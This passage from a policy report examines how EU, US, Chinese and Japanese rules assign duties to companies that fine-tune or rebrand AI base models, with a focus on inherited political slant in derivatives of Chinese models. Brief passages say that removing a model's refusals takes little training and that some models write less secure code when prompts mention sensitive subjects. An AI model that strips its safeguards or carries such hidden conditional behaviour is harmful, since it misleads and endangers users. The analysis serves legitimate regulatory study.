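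The Commission reads "free and open-source" strictly. A licence can require attribution, but the originator can't charge for use of the model. DeepSeek's MIT licence for R1 probably qualifies, but Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't, because large companies that offer the model as a service need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Harvey may therefore be entitled to documentation for Kimi K3 that a company building on R1 could not demand. The Commission describes that documentation as covering intended tasks, technical specifications and the origin of the training data, but its description doesn't require the originator to report how its model answers political questions.

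Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, and an open licence doesn't exempt them. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate models trained with less. The pretraining behind R1 took about a third of that amount.

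The provider of a system is the company that puts the finished product on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the product in its work. In Harvey's case, Moonshot provides the base model, Harvey provides the system, and a law firm that uses the system is a deployer. The law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models* that the model provider and the system provider can be different companies, each with its own duties.

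Those duties are light for most systems. Since August 2026, providers of chatbots have had to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, and deployers have had to label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates*. Neither group has to tell users which base model the product uses.

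An originator can also shift its model duties to a downstream company. If the originator clearly excludes distribution and use of its model in the EU, and a company builds the model into a product for the EU anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. A modifier should therefore check the licence for territorial limits as well as attribution terms.

The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

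Enforcement is more divided for AI systems than for models. With some exceptions, the EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises a system if the same company made both the system and its model. National authorities supervise most other systems. A product built on someone else's model may therefore have one supervisor for the model and another for the system.

### When a modifier becomes a model provider

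The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign is that the modification took more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

If a modifier does not know how much computation the originator used and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²².

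The main threshold is relative because a given amount of new data takes more computation to train into a large model than into a small one. In the formula used earlier for training computation, let N be the number of active parameters and D the amount of data. If the modifier retrains the whole model, N stays the same and cancels out:

(6 × N × D of the modification) ÷ (6 × N × D of the original) = D of the modification ÷ D of the original

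In practice, then, the test is whether the modifier trained on more than a third as much data as the originator did.

A modifier that passes the threshold takes on a provider's duties only for the modification. It documents what it changed, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the data it added. It doesn't have to reconstruct the originator's training data, which it usually couldn't do. The exception is a modifier that passes the threshold by changing a systemic-risk model. The Commission presumes that the new model also has systemic risk, so the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks.

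The guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on its own reading. The guidelines are dated 18 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the date as 18 July 2026, which is probably a slip rather than a reference to a revised version.

### Applying the test to real modifications

Perplexity's retraining of R1 falls far below the threshold. Training on its 40,000 examples took about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, according to the earlier compute estimate. The table compares this figure with each threshold and with a higher estimate that assumes longer examples and three passes through the data.

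| Threshold | FLOP | Multiple of the retraining | Multiple of the higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of R1's own training | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 62,000 | 8,200 |
| Fixed threshold, ordinary model | 3.3 × 10²² | 1,900 | 250 |
| Fixed threshold, systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 190,000 | 25,000 |

The first row slightly understates the gap because it counts only the pretraining of the underlying V3 model, not DeepSeek's later work on R1. To reach a third of the pretraining data, Perplexity would have needed about 4.9 trillion tokens, or 2.5 billion examples as long as those it used. Microsoft's correction of R1 used over ten times as many examples as Perplexity's, but if they were equally long, it would still fall short of a third by a factor of about 5,400.

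Commercial fine-tuning can come much closer to the threshold. Harvey trained Tenet on roughly 150 processors for two months. If each processor sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total would be about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is probably too high because processors often sit idle during reinforcement learning. Moonshot almost certainly used more computation for Kimi K3 than DeepSeek did for V3, which has a quarter as many parameters. The threshold, a third of Kimi K3's total, is therefore probably well above 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Harvey would then be below it, though not by a factor of thousands.

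The fixed thresholds could reverse this result. If Kimi K3 did not count as a systemic-risk model and Harvey could not estimate the computation used to train it, the threshold would drop to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and Harvey's own training could use more than twenty times that amount. A modifier in Harvey's position therefore has a good reason to make the estimate.

Cursor's Composer 2 appears to pass the test. Cursor says its own training made up about three-quarters of the computation behind the model, which is about three times the original model's computation and nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it probably has a model provider's duties, unless the model is now so specialised in coding that it no longer counts as general-purpose. But those duties would mostly concern Cursor's own training, which is unlikely to be the source of any slant on Chinese politics.

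### The objection that small changes can have large effects

Computation is a poor measure of how much a modifier has changed a model's behaviour. Naseh and colleagues found that ten censored examples can be enough to make a model censor most of its answers about Taiwan. Removing a model's refusals requires little or no training, so it can greatly change the model's behaviour while using very little of the computation that the Commission measures.

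The law firm Orrick raises a related problem in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Fine-tuning on new data can change a model's biases and risks, but the guidelines don't specify who must update its documentation when the modification falls below the threshold. Orrick thinks the duty implicitly stays with the original provider, which may not know about the change. The Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider what they have done.

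Orrick suggests that originators solve this by contract, for example by requiring modifiers to report changes and submit to audits. This could work for Moonshot and Harvey, which have reason to negotiate with each other. It is hard to imagine it working for Qwen, which has more than 170,000 derivatives. An originator that sets strict conditions could also lose its open-source exemption, as Orrick acknowledges, because the exemption depends on people being free to use and modify the model.

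Orrick also notes that the guidelines don't specify whether a company must add up its successive modifications, and advises companies to keep track of them. The question is harder when different companies modify a model in turn. If five companies each add a tenth of the original computation, together they add half of it, but each company stays well below the one-third threshold.

The Commission set a high threshold mainly to avoid burdening small companies. Many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and a Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* argued that those making small changes "should not be unduly burdened". The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few current modifications may meet the criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. It also assumes that an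 original provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change a model's systemic risk, which implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones.

The argument about burden seems strong, since most derivatives are probably experiments that almost nobody runs.

The assumption about foresight is weaker. DeepSeek could hardly have predicted which facts Perplexity's retrained model would get wrong.

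A lower threshold would also do little about political slant. The legal standard for becoming a provider is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and a model that starts or stops repeating official positions on Taiwan arguably hasn't changed in any of these ways. Even a modifier that did become a provider would have to supply documentation and a data summary, but wouldn't have to test the model's political answers.

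### High-risk systems

The rules for high-risk systems apply regardless of the amount of computation involved. They cover systems intended for sensitive areas such as education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, asylum and the administration of justice, as listed in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. Providers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, document the system and show that it complies before they sell it. After the 2026 amendments, these duties apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

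Under Article 25(1) of the Act, another company can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider's compliance assessment didn't foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. A small fine-tune could meet this definition, and a company that rebrands a high-risk system can become its provider without doing any training.

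Under draft Commission guidance described by Mondaq, even a general chatbot counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly usable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. Many companies that build chatbots on Chinese models will probably exclude those uses in their terms.

When a new company becomes the provider, the original provider stops being responsible for that version but must help the new one. The European Parliament and Council specified in 2026 that, where relevant to compliance, this help includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. A seller that knew its asylum tool repeated Beijing's account of Xinjiang would probably have to disclose this. An original provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

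A separate rule requires the supplier of the underlying model to agree in writing with the provider of the high-risk system on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model, and breaches can now lead to fines. The rule would therefore require DeepSeek to make such an agreement with a company that built an asylum tool on R1, but in practice a company that has downloaded a free model has little leverage over its developer.

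### Whether the Act discourages retraining

The China Media Project argues that the Act discourages companies from retraining Chinese models. Colville and colleagues write that a deployer that substantially retrains or rebrands a model takes on the heavier duties of a provider, so companies will limit or skip retraining to avoid paperwork and costs.

The Commission's guidelines give companies little reason to avoid retraining a general-purpose model. A company could repeat Perplexity's correction thousands of times before reaching the threshold for a provider's duties, and even then those duties would cover only the modification. The cost of such a correction, which might be roughly $205,000, is a much bigger deterrent. The effect of rebranding is less clear, because Orrick reads the EU's general product guidance as suggesting that a company selling a modified model under its own name could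 become its provider. That would be a reason to keep the original name, but it wouldn't make retraining less attractive to a company that had already changed it.

The argument has some force for high-risk systems in one situation. Suppose a city council buys a finished system for assessing benefit claims, finds a slant and retrains the model inside it. If the retraining counts as a substantial modification, the council becomes the provider and must show that the whole system complies. The council would be safer leaving the slant alone or asking the seller to fix it. The seller could reduce the problem by covering this kind of retraining in its original conformity assessment.

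A company that builds its own high-risk system on Qwen has no such incentive, because it is the system's provider whether or not it retrains the model. Its duties on data and bias also give it a reason to correct the problems it finds.

Colville and colleagues illustrate their concern with a chain of three companies. A developer outside the EU modifies and renames a DeepSeek model, and a European company then downloads the result and offers it to the public as a mere deployer. That classification is doubtful, because a company that turns downloaded weights into a public chatbot under its own name has normally built a system and is therefore its provider. But the example does show that the public might never learn that the product came from DeepSeek, and the Act's transparency rules wouldn't change that.

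### Whether any duty covers political slant

The AI Act places no general duty on providers to test for political slant or correct it, but a few narrower duties could cover such slant.

The clearest duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, who must look for and correct biases in their data that are likely to harm fundamental rights, health or safety, or lead to unlawful discrimination. If an asylum authority's tool played down the persecution of Uyghurs, it could affect an applicant's right to asylum, so the provider would probably have to deal with the slant. A tool that summarised the same events for a travel company would not be high-risk, so its provider would not have this duty.

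The 2026 amendments also allow providers and deployers of other systems and models to process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct certain biases. The new article "does not create any obligation" for them to do so. Most tests for inherited slant don't need personal data.

Whether political slant can be a systemic risk is debatable. The Act's definition includes foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, and recital 110 mentions democratic processes and the spread of false content. A model that gave millions of Europeans one government's account of events could plausibly fit that definition. However, systemic risks must also be specific to the most advanced models, and slant isn't, since Abeja's model repeated official positions with only 7 billion parameters. A provider could reasonably argue that the risk comes from a model's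 training and number of users, and has little to do with advanced capabilities.

The computation threshold limits this duty further. V3 and R1 fall below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the systemic-risk rules do not apply to them unless the Commission designates them. If a larger base model does have systemic risk, the duty belongs to its originator, and a modifier below the one-third threshold does not share it.

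The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law on online platforms, probably comes closest to a general duty. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks from their services, including risks to civic discourse, elections and freedom of information. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act make these assessments the starting point for examining AI built into such services. A search engine that answered questions with a derivative of Qwen would therefore have good reason to include slant in its assessment, but very few modifiers operate a service that large.

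### The Product Liability Directive

The AI Act lets regulators punish companies, but it doesn't give people harmed by a product a right to compensation. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a person can claim compensation for damage from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It doesn't cover free and open-source software that the developer supplies outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for that product.

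Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, counts as its manufacturer. If product safety rules set a test for substantial modification, that test applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of a hazard or increases the risk.

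The one-third threshold doesn't determine who counts as a manufacturer under liability law, because the European Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act and specifically exclude it. A modifier could use thousands of times less compute than the threshold and still be a manufacturer. For example, a company that sold a chatbot after editing out its refusals could be liable if the chatbot gave a user dangerous instructions and the user was injured.

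The directive also exempts a modifier from liability if the modifier proves that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. This defence is easy to apply to a car with new brakes and an old engine, but much harder to apply to a language model. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and even with an adapter, every answer depends on both the original weights and the adapter. A court would probably have to compare the answers of the base model and the derivative to decide whether the defect was inherited. The defence is also of little use to a company that sells a complete product under its own name, because that company is the manufacturer of the whole product.

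Slanted answers will rarely lead to a successful claim, because the directive allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. A user who is left with a false belief about Xinjiang has suffered none of these. An investor who loses money after reading a distorted account of Taiwan can't claim either, since purely financial loss is excluded. An asylum seeker whose lawyer relied on a slanted memo may be seriously harmed, but would struggle to show that the memo caused damage that the directive covers.

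Health is the most plausible exception. Chinese censors often suppress material on public health, and a user who relied on an answer that left out a real danger could become ill. The claim might still fail because the directive doesn't treat information itself as a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the Court of Justice rejected a similar claim against an Austrian newspaper. A reader had followed its advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours and suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker could argue that its answers are also information, while the injured user could reply that the defect is in the software that produced them. The courts have not yet decided this question.

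## Rules in the United States, China and Japan

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so the rules that apply to modifiers there come from California and from federal agencies' terms for buying software. China tests public AI services before they launch. Japan relies mostly on subsidies and voluntary guidance.

### California's training-data law

Under *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), anyone who "substantially modifies" a generative AI system for public use counts as its developer. A modification is substantial if it materially changes how the system works or performs, including through retraining or fine-tuning.

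California's law has no computation threshold. Perplexity's correction of R1 was thousands of times too small to count under the EU guidelines, but it would almost certainly count in California, because the new model answers questions that the old one refused. Even quantisation might count in some cases, since Rager and colleagues found that compressing a corrected model brought refusals back.

Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to publish a summary of their training data before each release. The law lists twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and type of data points, any cleaning of the data and its purpose, and any use of synthetic data. The duty covers only "the data used by the developer", so a developer that modifies another's model describes only its own training examples, not the original developer's. It also doesn't have to name the base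 model.

An originator that offers its model to Californians has the same duty. In principle, Moonshot would publish a summary for Kimi K2.5 and Cursor would publish another for Composer 2. But the law doesn't require Cursor to link the two, and a user who didn't know that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5 would have no reason to look for Moonshot's summary.

The law may require more disclosure about distillation. A modifier that trained on R1's answers would have to disclose its use of synthetic data, and DeepSeek is arguably a "source" of that dataset. But the modifier could argue that the source is whoever assembled the dataset, in which case DeepSeek's name might never appear.

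The law's definition of training includes testing, so a developer that tests its model for slant arguably has to describe the test data. But the law doesn't require such tests, and a developer that runs none has no test data to describe. None of the twelve items concerns a model's answers. Conventus Law notes that the law doesn't define a "high-level" summary and provides no compliance mechanism. A modifier could probably comply with a page of general statements.

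### California's frontier-model law

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This threshold is about 30 times the computation used to pretrain R1. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an earlier model.

The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the threshold, so a company that downloads a model's weights and trains them a little is probably not covered. It isn't entirely clear, though, whether a modifier must also count the originator's computation. If so, even a small fine-tune of a very large model would pass the threshold.

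Even extensive modification can fall well short. Suppose a company started from DeepSeek-V3 and, like Cursor, spent three times the original computation on its own training:

3.3 × 10²⁴ + 3 × (3.3 × 10²⁴) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about an eighth of the threshold, even with the originator's share included.

A frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new or substantially modified model, such as its languages, intended uses and restrictions. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain unsupervised attacks or crimes by a model, or a model escaping control. Slanted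 answers about Xinjiang fall outside this definition.

California nearly adopted an explicit rule for modifiers. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered fine-tunes of the largest models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to a California Assembly analysis. This threshold is similar to the EU's one-third rule but is a fixed amount. The bill, too, dealt with catastrophic harm, and Perplexity's correction used less than a millionth of the compute needed to reach the threshold.

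### Federal neutrality rules

A US executive order of July 2025 requires the AI models that the federal government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, tells agencies how to apply the order. The memo covers any language model an agency procures, however the agency then modifies or uses it, except in national security systems.

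The two principles treat inherited slant differently. Part of the neutrality principle concerns intent. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" that the user hasn't asked for, so a modifier could reply that it never chose the slant. The truthfulness principle doesn't depend on intent, so a model that denies what happened in Beijing in 1989 fails it whether the modifier added the denial or inherited it.

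Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable-use policy, user guidance, a way for users to report biased outputs, and a model, system or data card. None of these requests is directly about the base model. A reseller that passes on DeepSeek's own model card would reveal the base anyway. But a company that regards itself as the model's developer could supply its own card, which might not mention the base.

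An agency that wants more assurance can ask further questions, and some of these bear directly on inheritance. They include:

- what training or development took place outside the United States, and in which country
- what changes anyone made to comply with a foreign government's regulations
- what fine-tuning, filters or system prompts a vendor added to someone else's model
- how the vendor tested for bias, with results in several languages where necessary

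The question about foreign regulations is the best one for finding information guidance, but a developer who modified the model may not know the answer. Someone who downloaded R1, for example, can't tell which of DeepSeek's training choices were meant to satisfy China's content rules. Vought acknowledges that vendors closer to the original developer usually have more information.

The questions are also optional, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies don't have to apply the contract requirements to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, though they should check such models against the principles before use. An agency that downloads Alibaba's Qwen therefore faces looser rules than one that buys a product built on it. A US government website has used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations, according to a Reuters report in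 AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

### The draft federal contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has tried to turn these principles into contract terms. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have allowed contractors to use only "American AI Systems", defined as ones developed and produced in the United States. After industry objected, GSA replaced the ban in June 2026 with a duty to "maximize" the use of American models, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

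The revised draft allows incidental foreign components, including open-source ones, if they create no security or foreign-control risk. A Chinese base model that supplies most of a product's weights would be hard to describe as incidental.

The draft comes closer than any other American text to dividing responsibility along the supply chain. It defines four roles: the developer that trains or supplies the underlying model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it for a particular use, and the service provider that delivers the finished product. These correspond roughly to the originator, host, modifier and deployer. A company that fine-tunes a model might be both a developer and an integrator, because it both trains and adapts the model.

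The main contractor must pass the relevant duties on to the company in each role and ensure that the model is "developed and monitored" in line with the neutrality principles. As with the contracts Orrick suggested, this is awkward for open-weight models, because a company that downloads Qwen has no agreement with Alibaba to which it could add a clause. A contractor can monitor Qwen's answers, but it can't ensure that Alibaba followed the principles when developing the model. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the duties unworkable for open-weight developers.

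If a model breaks the principles, the contractor gets written notice and a chance to fix the problem. The contractor pays for removing the model only if it fails to fix the problem and the agency ends the contract. In effect, a contractor that sells a derivative model would have to correct its slant, no matter who caused it.

### The ban on DeepSeek derivatives

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went much further with one originator, DeepSeek. In an order signed in July 2026 and published in October, the department told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The removal order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026).

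Read literally, the order covers R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1, which Perplexity and Microsoft retrained to remove DeepSeek's censorship. A vendor can't exempt its model by showing that the correction worked. Only an agency can request an exception, and it must explain why it needs one, for instance because removal would disrupt a critical function (ExecutiveGov, *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*, 2026). It is unclear whether the order covers a model that only learned from DeepSeek's outputs, such as CTGT's student, because that depends on what "implementations" means.

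Most of DHS's reasons for ordering civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products concern data. DeepSeek stores user information in China, where the government can demand access, and researchers found serious vulnerabilities in its iPhone app. These are good reasons to avoid DeepSeek's own service, but weak reasons to avoid a derivative running on an American company's servers. DHS also warned that the models may contain security flaws and could generate inaccurate, biased or harmful content, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, and these two concerns could apply to derivatives.

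The order names DeepSeek but no other Chinese model, as CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out. That would be odd if bias were the main concern, because in CAISI's tests Kimi K2 Thinking followed party narratives in Chinese about as closely as DeepSeek's R1-0528 did.

### The wider dispute over Chinese models

The United States had imposed no comparable restriction on private companies by late November 2026. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List in 2025, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a licence. It had not done so by mid-October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). A listing would be hard to apply to weights that companies have already downloaded.

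The chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation on 20 November. Their report covers Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises much of it. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day and a fine-tuned model that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. The committees found the use of such models hard to track because companies don't have to buy anything from the original developer.

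The report is mostly about dependence, security and the copying of American models. But one of its concerns is researchers' finding that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive subject. A model built on one of these could inherit this behaviour, and a test of political answers would miss it. This would matter more to a company like Cursor than what its model says about Taiwan.

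The chairmen made twelve recommendations, including a standard for recording where models come from and an AI "bill of materials", which lists a product's components (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Either could require a modifier to name its base model. The chairmen also want systematic evaluation of Chinese models and a ban on "Chinese-developed" models in federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

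The proposed ban would need a definition of "Chinese-developed" that works for derivative models. Cursor says it did about three-quarters of the computation behind Composer 2, so a rule based on computation might treat the model as American, while one based on lineage would treat it as Chinese. Either rule would classify the model without establishing whether it has a slant.

Administration officials have discussed a milder step, which would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne. The aim is to discourage such use without restricting it. The plan would apply to companies like Airbnb, which uses customised Qwen models, so it would presumably cover derivatives. It was not clear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

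Such a disclosure would help testers, who need to know the base model. It would be less useful to customers, because it wouldn't distinguish a heavily corrected derivative from an untouched copy. Thomson Reuters, for example, told Reuters that it had "substantially retrained" its Qwen model for safety, accuracy and neutrality. A customer would want to know whether the retraining worked, and the plan as reported wouldn't require the company to show that.

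The plan would also miss slants that come from elsewhere. A company building on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick would have nothing to disclose, even though that model refused every request for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping. It is also unclear whether the plan would cover an American model trained partly on a Chinese model's outputs.

Some companies may avoid the issue by changing their base model. Cursor told the committees it might move away from Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to The Standard's *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*.

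Congress has concentrated on other parts of the problem. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee passed in April, concerns what Chinese developers take from American models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026). An American derivative would acquire a Chinese slant through distillation in the opposite direction, from a Chinese model to an American one. Penalties on a Chinese originator might still affect American modifiers, for instance by cutting them off from its next release.

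### China's checks on derivative models

China tests derivatives for their political answers, but it looks for the opposite slant from the one that worries foreign buyers. Its 2023 Interim Measures apply to companies that offer a generative AI service to the public in China, whether or not they trained the model from scratch. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. A company that fine-tunes Qwen for a public chatbot therefore generally has to show that its own version gives acceptable answers, even if Alibaba's original has already passed.

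The Measures also require base models to come from lawful sources. TC260's 2024 safety requirements specifically required a provider building on another company's foundation model to use one already filed with the authorities. On a plain reading, this ruled out building a public service on an unfiled foreign model such as Llama. It also meant that the state could check the same model lineage twice, first at the original developer and then at the company that modified the model.

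The national standard that took effect in November 2025 appears to have dropped the sentence about filed base models. This probably matters less than it seems, because the filing duty comes from the Measures and applies to the service itself.

In China, companies that call a filed model directly, without changing it, can register the application with the local internet regulator instead of making a full filing. Under a 2024 notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the application must display the filed model's name and filing number prominently or on its product page. If a company like Cursor offered an unmodified Kimi model there this way, it would have to give users the model's name and filing number.

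The assessment covers the 31 risks described earlier, including violations of core socialist values, so a modified model is more likely to pass if it keeps much of the slant that Perplexity and Microsoft tried to remove. R1 1776 would very likely fail. The developer of a Llama derivative that described the Tiananmen crackdown accurately would need to add a similar slant to pass.

Chinese officials have also recognised inheritance as a technical problem. In its 2024 AI safety governance framework, TC260 warned that flaws in a foundation model can pass to models that others develop or fine-tune from it. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) reports that the authorities have since begun building a national safety benchmark for large models, aimed at problems such as data leaks and hallucinations.

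These checks protect people in China who use generative AI services offered to the public. The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so the Chinese regulator does not check a foreign company that downloads Qwen and sells a derivative abroad.

### Japan's subsidies for domestic models

Japan has no binding rule that requires a modifier to test for slant or name its base model. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 calls for companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate problems and give advice, but it sets no fines. The government's guidelines for AI businesses are voluntary. Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes evaluation guidance that covers misinformation and manipulation, which a company could use as a starting point for testing for inherited slant.

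The Japanese government has more leverage through its funding. In 2024 the economy ministry and its research-funding agency, NEDO, launched GENIAC, a programme that subsidises the computing needed to develop foundation models. It has supported companies that continue training an existing model as well as those that start from scratch. Funding continued pretraining is a sensible use of limited money, since it can produce a good Japanese model for much less than a new one would cost. But it also allows a derivative of a Chinese model to be labelled a "domestic base model".

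How much the public learns about such a model seems to depend on the company. Abeja put "Qwen" in the names of its Qwen-based models, so anyone who looked them up could see the base. Rakuten, which also received GENIAC support, named no base model when it announced Rakuten AI 3.0. Rakuten may have told the ministry more in private, but the subsidy evidently didn't require it to tell the public.

Abeja's model still had the slant even though its base was named. The ministry could have made a short test in Japanese a condition of the grant without a new law, and the test could have found the slant before release.

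### The three countries compared

| Rule | Does it reach a modifier? | What must the modifier disclose? | Does it cover slant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Yes, even for a small fine-tune | Its own training data | No |
| California SB 53 | Only above 10²⁶ FLOP | Basic facts, and catastrophic risks if it is large | No |
| US neutrality memo | Yes, if it sells to an agency | A model card; more if the agency asks | Yes, but testing is optional |
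| DHS order | Yes, if it builds on DeepSeek | Nothing | It bans by origin |
| China's filing rules | Yes, for public services in China | Test results to the regulator | Yes, by the state's standards |
| Japan's GENIAC | Yes, if it takes the subsidy | Apparently no public naming of the base | Apparently not |

Suppose a company retrains Qwen and R1 until both describe the 1989 crackdown accurately in every language it tests. A US agency could buy the Qwen derivative, subject to the neutrality terms, but the DHS order would require it to refuse the R1 derivative even if the two gave identical answers. Japan could subsidise either. In China, the correction would probably keep both off the market, and a company that wanted to sell in all three countries would need a separate Chinese version that kept the original slant.

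## Who should verify and correct a derivative model

Few of these rules require anyone to check a derivative model for slant, and even fewer settle who should pay to remove it. Filling that gap involves testing models, correcting them and compensating people for harm. These jobs take different skills, and no single company has to do them all. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) covers a similar range of tasks for AI supply chains, the networks of outsourced models, data and tools behind many AI products.

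### Grounds for assigning a duty

The duty to verify and correct a derivative model could fall on whoever caused the slant, whoever can deal with it most cheaply, whoever profits from the product, or whoever is within a court's jurisdiction. These are unlikely to be the same party in the chain from Moonshot to Harvey's customers.

Causation is the most natural ground for assigning responsibility, but it is hard to apply when many people contributed to an outcome. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Thompson (2017) calls this the problem of many hands. Thompson was writing about individuals inside large organisations, such as the companies and agencies behind an oil spill, but the reasoning also applies fairly well to a chain of companies.

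Thompson holds people responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped cause it, and if they didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson rejects the excuse that someone else would have done it, because it would excuse everyone. Negligent ignorance is no excuse either. An executive who should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were likely can't plead that nobody predicted the particular mistake. By this standard, a company that builds a chatbot on Qwen in late 2026 can hardly claim to be surprised by a slant on Taiwan, though it might fairly be surprised by one on public health.

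The case for looking at cost instead comes from the economics of accident law. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish version of a Yale Law Journal article, start from a test for negligence associated with the American judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. Calabresi and Hirschoff show how this can waste money when the law also denies compensation to careless victims. Suppose that an injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim could prevent it for $50. The injurer may do nothing, knowing that the victim will either take the precaution or lose the case. The victim then spends $50 on something that should have cost $5.

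Calabresi and Hirschoff propose that, instead of deciding whether a precaution was worthwhile, a court should ask only which party was in the best position to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. That party, the cheapest cost avoider, would pay for the harm and so would have a reason to find the right precaution. Calabresi and Hirschoff acknowledge that the party who knows most isn't always the one who can act, in which case the court has to weigh one party's knowledge against the other's ability to act. Derivative models have this problem because the originator knows the training data and the modifier decides what happens to the new model.

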